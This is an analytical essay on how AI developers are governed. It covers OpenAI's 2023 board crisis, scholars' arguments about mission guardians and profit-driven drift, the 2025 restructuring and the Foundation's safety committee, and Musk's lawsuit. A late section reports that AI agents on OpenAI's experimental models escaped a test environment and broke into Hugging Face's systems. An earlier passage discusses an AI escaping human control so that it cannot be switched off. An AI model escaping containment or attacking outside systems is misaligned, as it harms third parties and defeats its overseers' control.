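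OpenAI's scheme failed the first of the four tests, whether it holds under pressure. The nonprofit kept its legal powers, but Altman's side got the decision to fire him reversed and most of the directors who had made it replaced. The fourth test is whether anyone can correct the guardians. If the directors were wrong about Altman, the staff and Microsoft did correct them, but the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft would have worked just as well if the directors had been right.

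### How much did long-termism explain?

Because Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, many people saw the dismissal as an attempt to slow AI down. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the EA funder, and in October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was strange for a director to do this. The directors' interest in a merger with Anthropic also fits this reading. It resembles the Charter's promise to help a like-minded rival, though that promise applied only if the rival was close to building AGI.

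The directors' recorded reasons fit a long-termist explanation much less well. Any board could object to a chief executive who misinforms it, whatever its view about future generations. Sutskever's memo was largely about management and was filled with evidence from Murati, who complained of chaos and conflicting promises. The directors did not halt any research or withdraw any product. They put Murati in charge partly because she already led research, product and safety, which would have been an odd choice if they had wanted OpenAI to change direction.

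The directors' beliefs about AI may still have affected how much dishonesty they would tolerate. McCauley said the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. The directors could not test the models themselves, so they depended on Altman's reports to know whether the company was following its own procedures. A director of an ordinary software company might forgive some evasiveness from a founder who had just produced ChatGPT, but a director who expected the next systems to be dangerous had less reason to wait.

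The mission does more to explain what the directors did after Friday. A board that served shareholders would have had to consider reversing its decision as soon as staff began to leave, because the company's value was leaving with them. OpenAI's directors held out until Tuesday. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent.

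That remark alarmed people who thought of OpenAI as a business, but it follows from the nonprofit's purpose, which was to make AGI benefit humanity, with or without OpenAI. A long-termist would have another reason to accept it, since one company's survival matters little compared with humanity's. Sutskever also feared the dangers of AGI and could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed with her, but he testified that his answer in November 2023 was definitely no.

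## What investors, founders and scholars concluded, 2023 to 2025

Jaan Tallinn had put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI start-ups, including Anthropic. "The OpenAI governance crisis highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes," he told Semafor while OpenAI's directors were still negotiating over Altman's return. "So the world should not rely on such governance working as intended."

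Semafor presented his remarks as part of a backlash against EA. Supporters of the movement replied that he had criticised a mechanism for controlling companies, not the philosophy. They were right about what he said. Someone can believe that future people matter enormously and still think a few part-time directors are a poor way to protect them, because higher stakes call for a more reliable safeguard.

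Tallinn's claim was also narrow. He said that the world should not rely on these schemes, not that nobody should try them. A safeguard that works half the time is worth having as long as nobody gives up another one because of it. One crisis at one company could not show how often such schemes fail, but in 2023 it was the only case in which an AI developer's guardians had used their strongest power. If a scheme's guardians made an expensive, unpopular decision and neither reversed it nor lost their seats, that would be evidence against his claim.

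### Directors with a mission and no owners

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture investor in OpenAI, drew a harsher conclusion. Less than a week before the dismissal, he had told an AI conference that people got hung up on structure: "If you're talking about changing the world, who freaking cares?" But after the directors acted, he wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an opinion piece for The Information, that their "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He thought impressive academic titles had given the directors a false sense that they understood how entrepreneurs innovate, and that the best companies follow founders who have risked everything.

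Semafor's reporter also complained that the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". She wrote that AI safety groups worried about bioterrorism but rarely consulted the people who already worked on biosecurity.

*Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023) answered both of them. Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded, so inexperience was an unlikely explanation. The article also compared Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried. In April 2018 early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm tried to force him out because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the legal power that OpenAI's directors had, so they resigned together, and he carried on for four more years.

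Khosla conceded that founders can abuse their position but held that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". That is a sensible rule for venture capitalists, because they can lose only the money they put into each company, and one great success pays for all the failures. It is a worse rule for a technology that might do unlimited damage to people who never invested. The subtitle of Khosla's article calls the concern about existential risk "misplaced", and if that is right, this objection fails. He therefore disagreed with the directors mostly about how dangerous AI is, and only secondarily about their lack of a stake in the company. It would support his view if guardians kept blocking products that rivals then released without harm, but OpenAI's directors had not blocked any products.

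People with no sympathy for investors also complained that nobody could correct the directors. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that a company, "and incidentally the rest of us", was at the mercy of four people who had barely explained themselves. They wanted corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity, rather than a return of power to shareholders, because a board that chooses its own members has no such claim, however good its intentions. The staff and investors who overruled OpenAI's directors did not represent the public either.

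### A purpose too broad to judge anyone by

Toner said the directors had dismissed Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission of benefiting humanity, while Khosla said they had kept medicine and education from humanity. Both appealed to much the same purpose, and no one could tell from its wording which of them was right.

Shareholders can judge a board by profits and the share price, which are imperfect measures but hard to dispute. No such figure exists for benefit to humanity, especially when most of the benefit lies decades ahead. Guardians can therefore argue that almost any decision benefits humanity, and critics can argue that it doesn't.

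The Harvard law professor Tallarita (2023) argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that schemes like OpenAI's, which make directors independent of investors and executives, remove a reason to chase profit without giving directors a reason to work hard for the mission. According to a summary of his argument in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), directors would also need incentives tied to the social goal, and perhaps outsiders to examine their decisions.

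Matteo Gatti, a legal scholar who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell (2024), explained that ordinary companies can manage with vague instructions because executive pay, the labour market, lenders and the threat of a takeover all push managers towards what investors want. Hardly anything pushes them towards a social goal. Gatti concluded that companies serious about such a goal would have to write much more specific contracts. But he pointed out that the lawyers who draft those contracts work for managers or investors, and nobody represents society in the drafting.

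Jesse Fried and his Harvard colleague Idan Reiter go further. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, which LexBlog published, they argue that only Ben & Jerry's had previously used "self-appointed mission guardians" who could override investors, and that those guardians ended up "both harming investors and achieving the opposite of their mission". One precedent is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since those guardians' power rested only on a contract. IMD, a Swiss business school, published a similar criticism of OpenAI's board, saying that the dismissal had backfired and that people with serious concerns about AI safety would now struggle to get a hearing in Silicon Valley. This criticism assumes that the directors meant to slow AI down, which their recorded reasons do not support.

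Guardians could answer the charge of vagueness by turning the broad purpose into narrower promises, for instance by publishing a test that a model must pass before launch. Ordinary company law also began with vague words such as "loyalty" and "care", and judges defined them case by case. A duty to humanity rarely reaches a court, so the guardians would have to define it themselves. They would have a good reply to their critics if they said in advance what would make them intervene, clearly enough that both sides in a later dispute could agree on whether they had kept their word.

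### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time, even when many owners want to keep them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their theory and adapts it to AI developers.

Hart and Zingales think that shareholders have consciences and would often accept a lower profit to avoid doing harm. They also think that companies are sometimes best placed to avoid it, since not burning coal is cheaper than cleaning the air afterwards. But when ownership is scattered, shareholders can end up selling to a buyer who will do the harm they want to prevent. In an invented example, shares in a clean company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to make the business dirtier and more profitable offers $110. An investor with 100 shares would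 gain $1,000 by selling but would willingly give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares decide the outcome, refusing has an expected value to her of just 50 cents and costs her $1,000. She sells, and so do thousands of others who would all have preferred the company to stay clean.

Directors can foresee a takeover bid, so they adopt the dirtier strategy before a bidder appears, to keep their jobs. Many also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, so the company gradually becomes dirtier even when no bid is expected. Founders can resist this by writing clean conduct into the charter, giving some shares more votes, or installing a board like a charitable foundation's.

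OpenAI and Anthropic used defences of this kind. The Harvard chapter's main claim is that they defended themselves against the wrong people. A private company has no scattered shareholders and no hostile bidders. Its profit pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in its future profits and whom it cannot do without. The drift then works like this:

1. An AI developer needs expert researchers and enormous computing power. A young one earns too little to pay for them in cash, and banks are unwilling to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity.
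2. The equity changes what these people want. An engineer on a fixed salary, or a supplier waiting for an invoice, prefers a stable company because a successful gamble earns them nothing extra. An engineer with shares may prefer the gamble.
3. The stakes grow with the company. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier.
4. Staff and suppliers can do what a passive shareholder cannot, which is to stop the work. Altman once said that OpenAI's would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, and skilled researchers can find another job within days.
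5. A board that threatens the value of the equity risks losing the people and the machines. It gives way, or it learns to avoid decisions that would provoke them.

In the last step, the guardians keep all of their legal powers, and an outsider reading the charter would notice no change.

Large technology companies have further reasons to protect an AI partner. Samsung had neither a strong AI business nor a close partnership with a start-up, and it lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind. Microsoft's shares fell on the news of Altman's dismissal.

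Tallarita adds two reasons to expect drift. The first is that a company's rules bind only the company, while its most valuable assets, its employees, can leave. When Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, hiring them would have been close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The second is that strict rules make it harder to raise money. Even if lawyers wrote a contract under which profit could never come first, investors would prefer a rival whose documents left the question open, so the strictest developer would raise the least. Tallarita allows that a watertight design may be possible, but writes that so far "no corporate planner has come up with one."

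CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) likened the OpenAI employees' threat to leave to "informal unionization without the actual union." It suggested that the threat could embolden workers in other industries to defy their boards.

The theory fits the events of November 2023 well, but that fit may be misleading. The Harvard chapter describes its account of what went on inside OpenAI as speculation, and money was only one possible motive for the staff. The staff of a charity that paid no equity might also have backed a popular chief executive. Calling the outcome drift also assumes that dismissing Altman served the mission. If the directors were wrong about him, the staff did the mission no harm by reversing their decision.

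Employees can also use their leverage to push for safety, since researchers who care about it are as scarce as any others. But their position is weak if all they can do is resign, because each resignation leaves behind a workforce that cares less. There would be evidence against the theory if employees with valuable shares sided with the guardians on a decision that made those shares worth less.

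The chapter considers granting employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that was itself drifting could not be trusted to do it, so the chapter suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Trust. Timing is harder to fix, because shares that vest after three years cannot be withheld over a danger that appears after fifteen, and few recruits would wait fifteen years to be paid.

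The other remedy is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff and suppliers in cash. With one kind of bond, the company would owe nothing if it met its social goals. Another, called "flexible low yield paper", would be cheap debt that turned into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the holdings of everyone who had pressed them to do so. Both ideas face the same shortage of money that led OpenAI to sell equity, because AI developers need billions and few lenders will accept a poor return for the sake of humanity.

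### The case for guardians

Supporters of these schemes start from the premise that ordinary boards have little incentive to prevent harm to strangers. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned that a board sheltered from shareholders would make safer choices. Most of the scholars agree that the problem exists and doubt only that these schemes would solve it. The argument holds only if the guardians can recognise a danger in time and are willing to act on it. It would be much weaker if developers with conventional boards regularly gave up as much profit for public safety as those with guardians did.

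A binding commitment might also attract customers and recruits. Customers cannot inspect a laboratory's safety work, so its claim to be careful is more believable if it has a structure that would be expensive to break. Earlier in November 2023, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Researchers who worry about AI may also prefer an employer that has bound itself this way. Tallarita, despite his doubts, comes close to this view when he writes that the best hope for private governance is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive".

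But the commitment has to be binding, and a few weeks after the president spoke, his own company helped show that OpenAI's was not. Semafor's reporter thought that talk of safety had mostly given OpenAI good publicity. Some recruits and investors will also dismiss the danger and choose a developer with fewer scruples and higher returns. And the better the commitment works as a business strategy, the less evidence it provides about the mission, since an ordinary board would make the same sacrifices if they paid for themselves. If a company weakened its scheme and its customers and staff stayed, that would suggest the scheme was probably not what had attracted them.

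The most modest defence of these governance structures is that a flawed check is better than none. Anthropic presents its Trust as an experiment. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford, worried that the idea of giving investors less power might lose support because OpenAI had handled it so badly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the outcome as rich people defanging a nonprofit, after which Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer's seat on the board. If that is right, it would be perverse to conclude that investors should have had more power from the start.

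This defence fails if the flawed check prevents a better one. Politicians may put off a law because the companies appear to be governing themselves. Semafor cited an ethnographic study in which researchers at UCLA and Princeton found that many of the AI safety community's policy recommendations amounted to keeping self-regulation or having no regulation. It is very hard to tell whether any particular law would have passed sooner without the companies' unusual boards.

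### Neither works without law

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had used the power that the schemes' supporters valued, and they argued against relying on it. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for others. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, but "unfortunately it didn't work." They now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to start building effective rules at once.

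Toner and McCauley's conclusion depends on OpenAI having been the most favourable case. It may have been in its purpose and formal powers, but it was a poor case in other respects, because its board was divided and had stopped filling its own vacancies, and it had a single supplier of computing. Anthropic's founders could reply that they had seen these faults and designed around them. If a company kept up costly precautions for years, with no law requiring them and against its investors' wishes, that would show that Toner and McCauley had generalised too quickly.

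Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine four days later. They disputed the account of Altman, citing the WilmerHale review, and said they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). But they agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation.

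The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that they had avoided the actual complaint, which was about candour, and had instead rebutted a charge nobody had made, that an immediate safety problem had led to the dismissal. Safety and candour were harder to separate than he suggested, since most of McCauley's examples concerned safety checks. A commenter on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) argued that a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal will naturally be open with his new directors for a while, so their experience is little evidence of how he treated the old ones.

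On the question of self-governance, the two boards disagreed less than their tone suggested. But a company can easily welcome regulation in general, as Schaake had pointed out the previous November in GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*. She recalled that Altman had encouraged Congress to regulate AI and, in the same week, threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union over its AI Act. She cared about a particular rule's aim, trade-offs and enforcement. She wanted "democratic governance, not corporate governance", because she thought deciding which risks a society should accept calls for public research and scrutiny. Even a company that chooses well has no standing to make that decision for everyone else.

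Tallarita reached the same conclusion with a more technical argument. No contract can foresee everything, so company law settles who decides when something unexpected happens. This works only if the decision can still make a difference. If an AI system escaped human control, a board with the legal right to switch it off might be unable to do so. He therefore wanted governments to impose controls like those on nuclear materials and biological hazards, with good corporate governance helping only in the meantime. Guardians could still refuse to build or release the system in the first place, so the argument weakens the case for them less than it seems to. A regulator who waited too long would also face the same problem as the board.

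A law, unlike a company's charter, can make the company's rivals wait too. That advantage stops at the border, so Gatti thought an international approach would be ideal. In mid-2024 he considered only the European Union's AI Act to be stringent regulation.

Legislators know less than developers do, and Schaake complained that members of Congress had asked Altman how to regulate him. Landemore and Tasioulas doubted that the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" could keep up. The case for law would be weaker if, even under strict rules, developers' own guardians caught dangers that regulators had missed. Some proposals combine legal requirements with internal oversight. Fan and Nguyen (2025), for example, would have the law require a board safety committee.

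A company's governance also affects which laws get passed. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends external regulation of AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it. A developer's board decides whether to lobby for or against a rule, and a board that answers only to shareholders will usually oppose rules that would cost them money.

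## OpenAI's restructuring and the fights over it, 2024 to 2026

When Toner and McCauley called for governments to step in, the attorneys general of Delaware and California already had authority over OpenAI's mission. Delaware's supervises the nonprofits that the state charters, and California's supervises charities that do business or hold assets there. Both began to use that authority when OpenAI tried to free its business from the nonprofit that controlled it.

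### Why investors wanted the old structure gone

In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, in which investors could own shares, earn uncapped profits and possibly sit on the board. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment from a failing company. If OpenAI had kept its structure, it would have owed its investors about 50 times the total it had ever received in donations.

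The condition did not change the nonprofit board's legal powers. The directors could still refuse to convert, but refusing would now have meant owing money to the investors OpenAI needed for its next round of funding.

Investors disliked the cap on their profits and their lack of a vote on the directors, who had dismissed Altman without consulting them. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that OpenAI had found its nonprofit status restrictive because it made raising capital and paying staff in equity hard. He expected the restructuring to make a stock market listing possible. Two months after OpenAI completed the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment in the company.

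### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control the company. The nonprofit would receive a large block of the shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The plan came from OpenAI's board, whose members were supposed to guard the mission. Nobody inside the organisation could have stopped them from giving up that role, because the directors chose their own successors.

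Former employees, Nobel Prize winners, nonprofit lawyers and much of California's philanthropic community objected. They mainly argued that control was the charity's most valuable asset, because a say over how a leading developer builds and releases its systems serves OpenAI's mission in a way that a fund for hospitals and schools cannot. OpenAI replied that it needed far more capital than its structure could attract, and that a well-funded nonprofit could do a lot of good. OpenAI was assuming that the nonprofit had to choose between money and control, but under the eventual deal it got both.

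Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They had an obvious interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also said at the time that it had decided after talking to their offices.

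Jennings spent several more months reviewing the revised plan and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to check it. On 28 October 2025 she issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The nonprofit kept control despite pressure from investors because two elected officials defended that control after the nonprofit's own board had offered to give it up.

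### Who owns the new company

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, then worth $130 billion, and rights to some additional shares. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns.

The Foundation gave up its claim to extraordinary profits in return for an ordinary owner's share of all profits. Suppose that the investors' old profit caps had totaled $500 billion, an invented figure, and that the nonprofit would have received everything above that. This example ignores the rights to further shares and any dilution.

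| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the nonprofit gets more under the new arrangement as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $676 billion. Above that, it gets less, and the gap grows with the payout. If AGI makes the company as rich as its founders thought possible, most of the money will now go to investors and staff.

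### Why the right to appoint directors matters more than 26 percent

The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the sole right to do so. With 26 percent of the votes in an ordinary company, it might not elect any directors, because the other shareholders could fill every seat if they agreed on a list of candidates.

Suppose the company's board refuses to release a model that would have added $50 billion to OpenAI's value. The Foundation gives up $13 billion on paper and the other owners give up $37 billion. In an ordinary company, those owners could replace the board at the next annual meeting with one that would release the model. At OpenAI they can complain, sell their shares or threaten to leave, but they cannot replace the board.

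The Foundation's right to appoint the board also survives dilution. If OpenAI doubled the number of its shares to raise money and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall to 13 percent, but it would still appoint the whole board. Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose votes new stock could dilute, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to limit how much its company raises.

The Foundation could still lose this control in several ways. Its board can give up the Class N shares at any time, or consent to new shares that carry a vote on directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that Bonta signed with OpenAI, requires the Foundation's written approval for such shares but exempts some issues of Class B shares, without specifying what votes those might carry. It also calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors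 "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but shareholders who could repeatedly dismiss a cautious board would have some influence over whom it chose.

A stock market listing might lead OpenAI to rearrange its share classes again. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public, with the timing of the listing undecided.

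The nonprofit can also lose control of the company while keeping its legal powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is too strong, since the nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023, although he returned within days. The directors who replaced them had less reason to try anything similar, because nearly all of them would also sit on the company's board and would have to remove themselves to remove its directors.

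### What OpenAI promised on safety

California's memorandum and Delaware's statement contain mostly the same terms. Under the term with the widest reach, OpenAI's charter requires directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone. A PBC's directors normally have to balance competing interests, but on these issues OpenAI's directors may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else against the mission.

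In the earlier example of the risky launch, an ordinary PBC board could lawfully decide either way, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' expected gain of $18.8 billion.

The rule restricts directors' motives more than their decisions. Directors who want to launch a model can argue that humanity benefits from having it sooner. They can also justify considering money by arguing, as the 2018 Charter does, that OpenAI has to stay at the front of the field to influence how AGI turns out, and that it needs revenue to stay there. The rule's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security issues. Halting a dangerous model surely counts, but hiring fewer people to monitor experiments could be treated as a budget matter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, points out that the company has never publicly explained where it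 draws the line.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and a contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. It can require precautions or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, a power Anthropic's trustees don't have. Bartlett thought the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

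But a model can also do harm while the company is still testing it, and halting its release would not prevent that. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it could intervene, but only if somebody told it about the tests in time.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information the directors get. The first chair under the new structure is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also had a year to appoint at least one more director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, some of it given by the company's chief compliance officer.

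The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change in the company's mission
- the loss or serious weakening of the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. It has no veto, so it would have to persuade a judge to stop a change. Three weeks' notice is a short time to prepare such a case, although Anthropic's trustees get only five days' notice of a comparable sale. The attorney general also meets members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

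Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so the memorandum's promises are much firmer than those in the Charter. But only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it. CalMatters also noted that important questions remained about the safeguards meant to keep the Foundation independent, and OpenAI did not answer the outlet's request for details.

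### The first year under the new structure

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that in many other cases its requests for more data before a final review had caused a delay without resistance. Outsiders have less evidence that Anthropic's Trust has an effect. Not For Private Gain called Kolter's testimony encouraging but pointed out that OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked for little that the company minded giving.

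In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. These were safety decisions, in which only the mission was supposed to count. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee before the attack. It later gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

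The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company, though it had hired people to make grants. When a lawyer at the trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The question was about research staff, so his answer doesn't prove that he had forgotten the committee, but he described the nonprofit as a grantmaker even though it has the legal power to stop a release.

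For most of the year, Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Their companies are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees.

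With Christiano's appointment, the Foundation has two directors, Christiano and Kolter, who can judge technical evidence for themselves. Anthropic's Trust has had fewer since Christiano left it. If the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, who also run the company, want to go ahead with something, the two can question them, warn the state or resign in protest, but they can't outvote them.

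A year after the deal, other critics concluded in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They suspected that it had appointed Christiano for good publicity after the Hugging Face attack. They also listed business ties revealed by documents in the Musk case. About two months after the memorandum, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The critics called this a pattern of self-dealing. Such a contract can still be fair if directors without a stake approve it on good terms, but those directors are harder to find on a board where so many members have outside interests.

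Their charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker than it sounds. It rests on the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form for 2024, which no longer included the word "safely". The memorandum required OpenAI to leave a different text unchanged, the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the company, found no public change to that purpose since the restructuring.

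OpenAI gave its fullest answer to complaints about its safety record in November 2026, when California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He added that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, which may excuse the engineers but doesn't explain what the committee knew.

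### A guardian worth $167 billion

On 1 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. It had begun that year with about $14 million. It was now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

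The OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, but this is not a fair measure of its giving because it owned the shares for only the last two months of that year. In March 2026 it pledged to give at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is still only about 0.6 percent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent a year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

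The money also complicates the Foundation's role as a guardian. OpenAI's original nonprofit had little to lose if the company's value fell, unless profits passed the caps. Now a 1 percent fall in the company's value costs the Foundation about $1.4 billion, more than its whole grant programme for the year. Its directors don't personally receive the gains, but every cautious decision that lowers the share price leaves less money for curing diseases. On safety issues the directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests, even though the Foundation is now one of the largest stockholders.

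Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people tend to focus on whether the new wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thought it was equally important whether the product itself served humanity as OpenAI had intended. A foundation could give away billions wisely and still fail at its mission if the company it controlled released something disastrous.

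### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". His main claims were breach of charitable trust (diverting assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to another). He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

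OpenAI's lawyers answered that OpenAI had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and that a nonprofit could not afford to develop advanced AI. They also called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In early 2018 Musk had himself proposed taking control of OpenAI, through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging OpenAI into his car maker, Tesla.

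After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates, counted back from the lawsuit, as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit company and Microsoft's first billion in 2019, and the jury found that he had known, or should have known, long before he sued.

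The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Time limits on lawsuits are a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to stop a charity from drifting from its mission. In 2019 a donor could see that OpenAI had taken on investors but could hardly have proved that it had abandoned its mission, because the nonprofit was in full control and profits were capped. By the time the evidence was stronger, the period for suing had run out. The case did bring out useful facts, including Kolter's account of his committee, which OpenAI had not published.

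### Who can enforce a charitable mission

Members of the public can't sue to enforce OpenAI's mission, and investors will seldom sue to make the company earn less. The nonprofit's directors can enforce the mission, but in December 2024 they proposed giving up that power. The remaining enforcers are the attorneys general. Jennings is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people, but under state law she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

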